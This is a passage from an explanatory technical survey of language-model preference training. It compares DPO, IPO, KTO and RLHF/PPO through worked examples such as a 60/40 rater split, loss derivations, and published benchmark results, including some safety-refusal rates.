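The argument is that a language model can produce only some sets of implicit rewards. It has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so most combinations of probabilities are out of reach. Each policy the model can reach has its own set of implicit rewards. If none of these sets matches the true scores, a problem statisticians call misspecification, DPO finds the nearest set. Which set is nearest depends on which pairs the raters compared and how often, because a pair that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much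 as a pair that appears once.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the best, second-best and worst response are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. At the start θ is 0, so all three are equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst. Raters usually choose the second-best, so DPO raises θ to match their choices, but this also lowers the probability of the best response.

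RLHF's reward model can learn all three scores from the same comparisons, since even a rare pair supplies enough votes when data are unlimited. Reinforcement learning then picks the value of θ with the best balance of score and penalty, and that value is negative. At β = 1 the policies work out as follows:

| Response | True score | Start | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
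| Second-best | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average score | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO makes this policy worse than it was before training. If the raters had mostly compared the best response with the second-best, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction. The reference policy gives each response a one-in-three chance, so poor coverage doesn't explain the failure.

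A policy with one parameter is far simpler than a language model, so the example shows that the failure can happen, not how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty confines the corrections to directions that don't affect RLHF's solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The large difference fits their diagnosis but doesn't show that misspecification caused DPO's lower score.

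Wills and colleagues study a different mismatch, in which no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. The log-odds of a comparison are the logarithm of the votes for divided by the votes against. If scores exist, the log-odds for a over b plus those for b over c must equal those for a over c. For example, if 60% of raters prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, then 69% must prefer a to c. If the real figure is 55%, no scores can reproduce all three results, even though the majority preferences still give the order a, b, c. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from this rule and prove that the departure limits how well DPO can predict choices. A larger network doesn't help, and neither would going back to RLHF, whose reward model also gives each response a single score.

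### Why unanimous raters are a problem

Azar and colleagues objected to how DPO behaves when raters agree. Suppose all 100 raters prefer the warm response to the blunt one. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward between the two responses grows, from 0.007 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap minimizes it. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and the probability of the warm response goes to 1.

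The policy moves all its probability to the warm response whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gives that response a probability of 0.2, the move produces a KL divergence of 1.61, so the penalty cannot exceed 1.61β. The reward gap grows without limit and eventually outweighs the penalty. A developer who sets a very large β to keep the policy close to the reference therefore gets the same final policy as one who sets a tiny β.

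An answer that everyone prefers may deserve a probability near 1, but most unanimity in preference data arises because few raters were asked. If 80% of people prefer a, three randomly chosen raters will all pick the same response about half the time. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, and a single vote is always unanimous. In the panicked speaker's case, asking one rater instead of 100 would produce a 1–0 win for the warm response 60% of the time and for the blunt one 40% of the time. Trained on either result alone, DPO would be led to a policy that always gives the winning response. In a real network, similar prompts with opposite verdicts reduce this effect because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, but the loss itself does nothing to reduce it.

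In theory, RLHF has the same flaw, because unanimous votes require infinite scores there too. Azar and colleagues argue that it does less damage in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the most lopsided comparisons and never reaches infinite scores. The reward gap in the second stage is therefore finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO loses this accidental protection when it drops the reward model. Developers can and do stop DPO training early, but then the stopping point limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, which β was supposed to do.

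### From log-odds to win rates

To locate the source of the problem, Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective, ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi), of which RLHF and DPO are special cases:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\Big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy π generates a response y, and a fixed policy μ, which produced the dataset, generates a response y′ for comparison. The share of people who prefer y to y′ is p\*. The function Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, converts that share into a reward. The constant τ has the same role as β, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

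If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. With this Ψ, winning over the last few dissenters raises the reward greatly. Raising a response's share from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 and raising it from 99% to 100% adds an infinite amount.

IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The reward is now the share itself, so going from 50% to 60% raises it ten times as much as going from 98% to 99%. A response's reward becomes its average chance of beating another response drawn from μ. This average, which the Borda voting rule also uses, can never exceed 1, so it can't overwhelm the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which builds one of its training methods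 on IPO, gives the same reason for IPO's resistance to overoptimization.

The best policy again has a closed form, with the average win rate p\*(y ≻ μ) in place of the score. Comparing two responses removes the normalizing term, as it did for DPO:

$$h(y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi(y')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

The left side, h, measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. The right side contains win rates that nobody knows exactly, but Azar and colleagues prove that single votes can stand in for them. Each comparison enters the calculation twice. Read as "the winner beat the loser", it sets a target of 1/τ for h. Read in the other direction, it sets a target of 0. The two squared errors combine into one, with a target halfway between:

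$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(h_\theta(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta$ is h for the policy in training, which equals the gap between the log-ratios log(π_θ/π_ref) of the preferred and the rejected response.

DPO's loss always falls as the gap in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses widens. IPO's loss is zero when that gap reaches 1/(2τ) and rises beyond it.

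### IPO on the 60/40 example

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. Each of the 60 raters who chose the warm response a contributes a target of +5 for the gap, and each of the 40 who chose the blunt response b contributes −5. The average of these targets minimizes the total squared error, so the gap settles at 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. The odds of a to b rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e (about 0.68), and the policy gives the warm response with probability 0.40. If all 100 raters choose a, the gap is 5, the odds are 0.25 × e⁵ (about 37), and the probability is 0.97.

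DPO at β = 0.1 gives 0.94 and 1 in these two cases, so IPO appears to give the minority far more weight. Much of that difference arises because τ and β are in different units. When raters split almost evenly, IPO with a given τ behaves like DPO with a β four times as large. The last column of the table adjusts for this.

| Raters who prefer a | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
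| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.83 | over 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.97 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

With comparable settings, IPO and DPO treat a 60/40 split almost identically and differ only as the raters approach unanimity. IPO corrects how DPO handles agreement but does not treat disagreement specially. Lowering τ to 0.025 gives the warm response a probability of 0.93 under IPO, close to DPO's 0.94. Only a τ of about 0.056 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split, and that value would change with a different reference policy.

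### What IPO gives up

The finite target that restrains IPO can also stop training before the preferred response becomes the more likely one. At τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which multiplies the preferred response's odds by about 148. If the reference policy made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, IPO reaches zero loss with the rejected response still nearly seven times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves in general that ranking every pair correctly requires a margin large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias on each one. Such biases are common because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens, so small differences multiply. Lowering τ raises the target, but for every pair at once.

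IPO also sets the same target gap for every recorded win, whether narrow or overwhelming. If the gap for a pair has already passed the target, perhaps because of training on other pairs, the squared loss reduces it even though the policy ranks the pair correctly.

The score's meaning also changes, from a predictor of choices between any two responses to a response's win rate against those written by the dataset's source. A mediocre response can have a high win rate if that source wrote many poor ones. In exchange, IPO doesn't need to assume that preferences fit any set of scores.

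Like DPO's loss, IPO's loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss keeps this ratio near the reference policy's ratio without keeping the probabilities themselves near their old values. In the example with the joke, IPO would also give the same loss to a policy that jokes 10% of the time and one that jokes 90% of the time. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where a response is missing from the data and infinitely many policies therefore have the same minimal loss. When Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO, likelihood displacement appeared again.

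### Evidence that IPO helps

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of possible responses and no language model. One dataset held three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large. These tests confirm that the mathematics works as described, but don't show whether overfitting to unanimous pairs is a serious problem in real training.

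In later experiments with language models, IPO had a modest and uneven advantage over DPO. Gopalan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.7% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly after IPO training on UltraFeedback, compared with 27.1% after DPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were nearly equal, at 47.2% for IPO and 46.6% for DPO. They also ran four tests on each of two smaller models, measuring how often the model gave the better of two responses a higher probability. IPO did better than DPO in three of the four tests with Llama-3.2-1B but worse in three of the four with Qwen3-0.6B.

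Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, compared DPO and IPO on three preference datasets while studying a different question. They counted how often an independent reward model scored the trained model's response above the response the model gave before preference training. Averaged over the datasets, DPO and IPO were level for OPT-13B, at 58.4% and 58.3%, and IPO was slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-14B, at 74.6% against 73.7%. With both models, IPO did better on Anthropic's dialogue data and worse on the Reddit summaries. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or so may be chance. The experiments also didn't separate pairs on which raters agreed from pairs on which they were divided, which is where IPO and DPO should differ most.

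## How does KTO learn from single responses marked good or bad?

RLHF, DPO and IPO all learn from preference pairs, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most feedback in practice is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on these labels directly, so each example is a prompt, a response and a mark of good or bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the shape of the loss function from a psychological theory of how people judge gambles.

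### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options. People in this theory don't judge an outcome z by its total worth. They judge it as a gain or a loss from a reference point $z_0$, and losses weigh more. With the median values from experiments on monetary gambles, the perceived value is

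$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

A $100 gain has a value of about 58 and a $100 loss about −129, so a person with these values would refuse to bet $100 on a coin flip. Because the exponent is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first.

In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref), which measures how much more likely training has made a response. An increase counts as a gain if the response is good and a loss if it is bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and the diminishing effect of further gains and losses, but replaced the power function with the logistic function because its exponent made training numerically unstable.

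KTO represents loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, with two adjustable weights. Both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. The theory also says that people overestimate the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this out because users never see the full range of responses a model could give. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later added it to KTO and other methods in *Humanline*. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money, so the case for KTO has to rest on its results.

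### The loss, term by term

For a response y to a prompt x, write the log-ratio as $r_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. KTO turns it into a value:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value:

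$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(y)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda_D$ applies to good ("desirable") examples and $\lambda_U$ to bad ("undesirable") ones, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to y. The loss is $\lambda_y$ minus the value, and the $\lambda_y$ term only keeps the loss from going below zero. A larger β makes the value level off sooner, which in practice tends to keep the policy closer to the reference policy, as in DPO.

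The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. Measuring it properly would require generating new responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. For example, the question about stage fright might be paired with a soup recipe. The average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative, becomes the reference point for the whole batch. The correctly matched responses would give a poor reference point because they are often in the dataset for being very good or very bad. The estimate is biased, and training treats it as a constant.

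If the model raises the probability of a good response in a way that also raises the probability of unrelated text, the reference point $z_0$ rises too and the value barely improves, which discourages such changes. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero, scores fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

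To follow one update of each kind, suppose training has made each token in a 300-token response 4% more likely. The response's log-ratio is then about 12. Let β be 0.1, both weights be 1 and the reference point be 2.

- If a user marked the response good, its value is σ(0.1 × 10), or 0.73, and its loss is 0.27. The update raises the response's log-probability with a strength of βσ(1 − σ) = 0.1 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.020.
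- If a user marked it bad, its value is σ(−1), or 0.27, and its loss is 0.73. The update lowers the log-probability with a strength of 0.1 × 0.27 × 0.73, which is again 0.020.

The two strengths are equal whatever the log-ratio. With equal weights, a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same response therefore cancel exactly.

The strength peaks at 0.025, when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and falls on both sides. If a good response's log-ratio is 50 below the reference point, the strength is only 0.0007, so the response has almost no effect on training. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that ignoring such an example can sometimes help, because it may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

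### Labels without partners

Because KTO doesn't need pairs of responses, developers can use any record of success or failure. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it to train agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They marked a whole search session good if it was complete and the evidence supported its answer. Bad sessions included those in which the agent answered wrongly, ran out of time or settled too early on a plausible candidate.

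Such labels are rarely balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The rule comes from experiments, and it leans toward gains where human loss aversion leans toward losses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more, they suggest leaning the other way.

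Most public preference datasets contain comparisons, so researchers testing KTO usually split each pair and mark the winner good and the loser bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. KTO then trains the model to avoid the worse of two excellent responses and to produce the better of two terrible ones.

A pair also guarantees that the good and the bad response answer the same prompt. Without that guarantee, good and bad responses can differ in subject as well as quality, as Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, for example, most of its thumbs-ups come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-downs from coding prompts. The paper's method, BCO, estimates how likely each prompt is to appear among the thumbs-ups and gives more weight to thumbs-downs on prompts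 where that likelihood is higher.

User labels can also be unreliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes feedback in real conversations as a noisy learning signal, although OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

### How well KTO worked in its first tests

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's response was better than the dataset response that supervised fine-tuning uses as its target. When both methods followed supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning first, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. Skipping fine-tuning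 also made DPO-trained models write much longer responses and tend to invent entire conversations, while the length of KTO-trained models' responses stayed about the same.

KTO showed its clearest advantage with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. The model's GSM8K score was 39.0% before preference training, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. It still reached 50.0% after KTO with only one response from each pair, which halved the data. But on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, the model scored 31.2 after KTO and 36.5 after DPO.

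To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs, the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and kept all the bad ones, leaving most bad examples without a matching good one. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, the model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data.

They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, keeping only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO when trained on all the data. With margins of error near 4 points, these results are too close to rank the methods. The gap between the two full-data models was wider with human judges, who preferred KTO's responses to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1%.

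These experiments show that KTO can learn without pairs, but the researchers derived every label from a preference dataset, not from chatbot users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. KTO also doesn't always beat DPO. Jung and colleagues found that on Anthropic's dialogue data, KTO improved the model only about half as much as DPO did.

### KTO on the 60/40 example

Splitting the 100 comparisons about the panicked speaker gives the warm response, a, 60 good labels and 40 bad ones. The blunt response, b, gets 40 good and 60 bad. With equal weights of 1 and a fixed reference point, write $u_a = \beta(r_\theta(a) - z_0)$. Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), the average value of the labels on a is

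$$0.6\,\sigma(u_a) + 0.4\,\big(1 - \sigma(u_a)\big) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(u_a)$$

This always rises as a becomes more likely. For b, the same calculation gives 0.6 − 0.2σ(u_b), which always rises as b becomes less likely. There is no balance point, so for any β, training pushes the probability of the warm response toward 1. Recalculating the reference point for each batch changes how fast the probability moves, but not its direction.

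This happens because bad labels cancel good ones. On the warm response, 40 bad labels cancel 40 of the good ones at every stage of training, and the remaining 20 raise its probability. The 40 dissenting raters slow training but don't change where it ends. Under DPO, the same votes hold the probability at 0.94 when β is 0.1. KTO reaches 1 for any majority, even 51 to 49, while DPO reaches it only when raters are unanimous.

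A method can train on single labels without ignoring the minority of raters. BCO also trains on them, but it uses a logarithmic loss like DPO's, which is lowest where σ(u_a) equals 0.6. Its policy gives the warm response a probability of 0.999 at β = 0.1 and 0.65 at β = 0.4, so the split among raters still has some influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a logarithmic version of KTO, but it scored lower than the standard version, which ignores the minority, by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

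The table shows how unequal weights change the policy when β = 0.1 and the starting probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Each net push is the weighted share of good labels minus the weighted share of bad ones.

| λ_D | λ_U | Net push on a | Net push on b | Final probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
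| 1 | 2.25 | −0.3 | −0.95 | 0 |

The minority starts to affect the result only when $\lambda_D$ is more than 1.5 times $\lambda_U$, the upper end of the recommended range. Training on only the good labels reproduces the raters' split, much as supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses would. With the human level of loss aversion, 2.25, the labels push both responses down, and the policy ends up always giving the blunt response because it started out more likely. The choice of weights also has to take accuracy into account, since raising $\lambda_D$ to 2 in the Zephyr tests lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 43.0%.

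### Robust to noise, or deaf to a minority?

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of the equal-weights result. Suppose a share p of raters, more than half, prefers a to b and the rest prefer b. DPO's best policy still gives b more often than a whenever

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)$$

In the 60/40 example, this happens at any β above about 0.29. A KTO update with equal weights always raises the odds of the majority's choice, which matches the calculation above. The paper presents this as an advantage because KTO has a better worst case when feedback is contradictory.

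Always giving the majority's choice is an advantage if the 40 raters in the minority made mistakes. When each of 100 raters independently has a 60% chance of recognizing the better response, the majority is right about 97% of the time. In that case, the blunt responses that DPO still produces 6% of the time at β = 0.1 are probably errors.

If the 40 really want blunt advice, the same policy never gives it to them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which developers should fix, from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences, which they should record and study. KTO's equal-weight loss treats both alike. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that developers can't tell which kind is present from anonymous choices alone, however many they collect.

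Ethayarajh and colleagues partly attribute KTO's strong results to noisy feedback in public datasets, which comes from many people whose preferences probably contradict one another. They are therefore counting real differences of opinion as noise. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that KTO resolves contradictions in the majority's favor and that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They add that cheap binary labels could make it easier to collect feedback from underrepresented groups and to give different users different models.

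KTO may also keep more probability on the minority's preferred response when people rate each response separately instead of choosing between them. Suppose the same 100 people rate both responses, and 90 approve of the warm one and 80 of the blunt one. The net pushes are then +0.8 and +0.6, and KTO at β = 0.1 settles at a probability of about 0.57 for the warm response. The same people could still split 60/40 if asked to choose between the two.

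## Which method performs best, and under what conditions?

None of RLHF, DPO, IPO and KTO consistently performs best across the published comparisons. Their ranking changes with the size of the model, the task and how much effort researchers put into tuning. Training on responses the model generates during training usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, provided the responses are scored reliably. The choice among DPO, IPO and KTO usually matters less than the data.

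### Recent head-to-head tests

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO and KTO on about 9,700 instruction-following examples and 10,800 safety examples. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared the responses with reference answers. DPO and KTO gave the most factually accurate answers when the prompts differed from the training data. PPO had the best balance between keeping answers short and suggesting a safe alternative when refusing a request.

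The safety results differed more. Before preference training, the model complied with 58% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, a test set from outside the training data. That rate fell to 13% after DPO, 18% after PPO and 31% after KTO. On a second outside set, DataAdvisor, it fell from 91% to 3% after DPO and 0.4% after PPO, but only to 37% after KTO. KTO did slightly better than PPO on requests like those in the training data, so testing only on such requests would not have revealed its weakness.

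That ranking did not hold for another model. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained OLMo-3-7B on prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence. When they skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, the KTO-trained model responded safely to 76% of the violence prompts and the DPO-trained model to 58%.

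Their largest experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and also tested it on news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| Training, on Reddit data only | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
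| Then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues find that training data from the new domain matters more than the choice of method. Their experiment supports this more strongly than their conclusion that offline methods over-specialize and GRPO prevents it. GRPO has a small gap between Reddit posts and news articles mainly because it improved so little on Reddit posts, and on news it is almost level with DPO and PPO. When the fine-tuning stage also included news summaries, DPO reached 68.5% on news and GRPO 60.7%. With OLMo-3-7B, GRPO had the larger gap, at about 8 points compared with about 1 for DPO.

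Two larger benchmarks compared many more algorithms. In one, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) ran over 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. They tuned every algorithm equally, trying three values for each of three settings. IPO, DPO and GRPO ranked near the top, along with REINFORCE (an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm) and a method that imitates the best of several sampled responses. PPO ranked lower. However, their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well offline DPO performs.

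Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, using preference pairs that the models generated themselves. The ranking changed with size:

| Training | Accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
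| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A form of GRPO | 58.0% | not tested |

SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy, moved from last place to first. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only half a point on MATH, a harder set of problems.

Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss, with five runs each, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin. This is limited evidence that the loss doesn't matter. The best alternative averaged 4 points more than DPO, and five runs may be too few to confirm a difference of that size after the strict correction for testing so many methods at once. The experiment also used no human preferences, and DPO, IPO and KTO should differ most when trained on them.

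IPO's modest lead over DPO in the tests by Gopalan and colleagues didn't appear in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* either. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used the same dataset, UltraFeedback, and found DPO ahead. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges open-ended answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rate with Llama-3-8B was 18.2%, compared with 14.4% for IPO. With Mistral-7B, the rates were 15.1% and 11.8%.

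### The dispute over PPO and DPO

DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it was cheaper and easier to run than PPO. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They and others mostly favored PPO, with conditions. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) summarizes this work as finding PPO generally better if developers use large batches, rescale the advantages and gradually update the reference policy. PPO also scored slightly higher on several benchmarks in the Tülu studies, which test openly published training recipes, according to Spangher and colleagues.

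The margins between methods were often small. In *OpenRLHF* (2024), PPO's responses beat those of the starting model 63.5% of the time, and DPO's did 60.1% of the time. The test had only 160 prompts, so chance could easily explain the 3.4-point difference.

PPO's advantage seems to depend on the quality of its reward model. According to *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), earlier comparisons gave PPO an average lead of about 1%, but about 10% when it trained on a "gold" reward model, the one that defines the true score. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its online training had a win rate of about 86% with the true reward and 53% with a learned one, which is 33 points lower. Offline DPO using labels from the true reward reached about 82%, about 4 points below online training with that reward.

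Longer training can also change the result. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DPO got worse as training on summaries continued, so the paper reports DPO's results after 100,000 examples and PPO's after 300,000.

### Why fresh responses tend to help

Online training samples responses from the current policy, so it can catch behavior that a fixed dataset never covers, such as the jokes that no rater saw in the panicked speaker's case. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid method, HyPO, that keeps DPO's loss on the original pairs and samples new responses only to measure the KL divergence. HyPO's KL penalty would still take the jokes into account, even though nobody had rated them.

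Fresh pairs also reflect the model's current mistakes, whereas comparisons of an old model's answers may teach it to avoid errors it no longer makes. But sampling can't supply good responses that the policy almost never produces, a limit that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also notes. For example, when Janiak and colleagues used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 responses sampled from the model before preference training, the chosen responses still complied with 88% of DataAdvisor's harmful requests. PPO used the same reward model but changed the policy step by step until refusals became common.

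Online methods often beat DPO even when their reward model is trained on the same comparisons and from the same starting network. This is surprising because a reward model can't add information that the comparisons lack, and neither explanation fully accounts for it.

Swamy and colleagues suggest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that reinforcement learning can outperform DPO because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognize a good summary, while writing one takes a much more complicated policy. With limited data, a reward model can learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under it. DPO has to find the policy directly from the comparisons, among many more possibilities. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning's advantage should shrink on tasks where checking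 an answer is as hard as producing one.

Zhang and colleagues tested part of this argument using a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained a smaller reward model and a DPO policy from the same Pythia network on the same comparisons. The smaller reward model's predicted preferences were closer to the true ones, and it was better at identifying the best and worst of up to 16 responses. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, DPO's implicit reward memorized the labels, while the separate reward model stayed at chance. A separate reward model adds only one small layer to the network, whereas DPO's implicit reward sums log-ratios over every token, which makes it far more flexible and more prone to fitting noise.

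### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is a compromise between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' version, developers first fit a reward model to the original comparisons. The current policy then generates several responses to each new prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst. The process repeats for three rounds with different prompts.

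*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that extra rounds of training on new responses improved the model more than giving offline DPO a larger dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7% against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Iterative DPO didn't overtake offline DPO until the third round, after scoring 41.2% and 61.8% in the first two.

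Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit offline with DP3O, which fits a reward model and uses its predicted probabilities to soften the win-or-loss labels in the original dataset. They call its 68.0% comparable to iterative DPO, but by these figures it closes about half the gap. The separate reward model therefore explains a good part of the online advantage, but probably not all of it.

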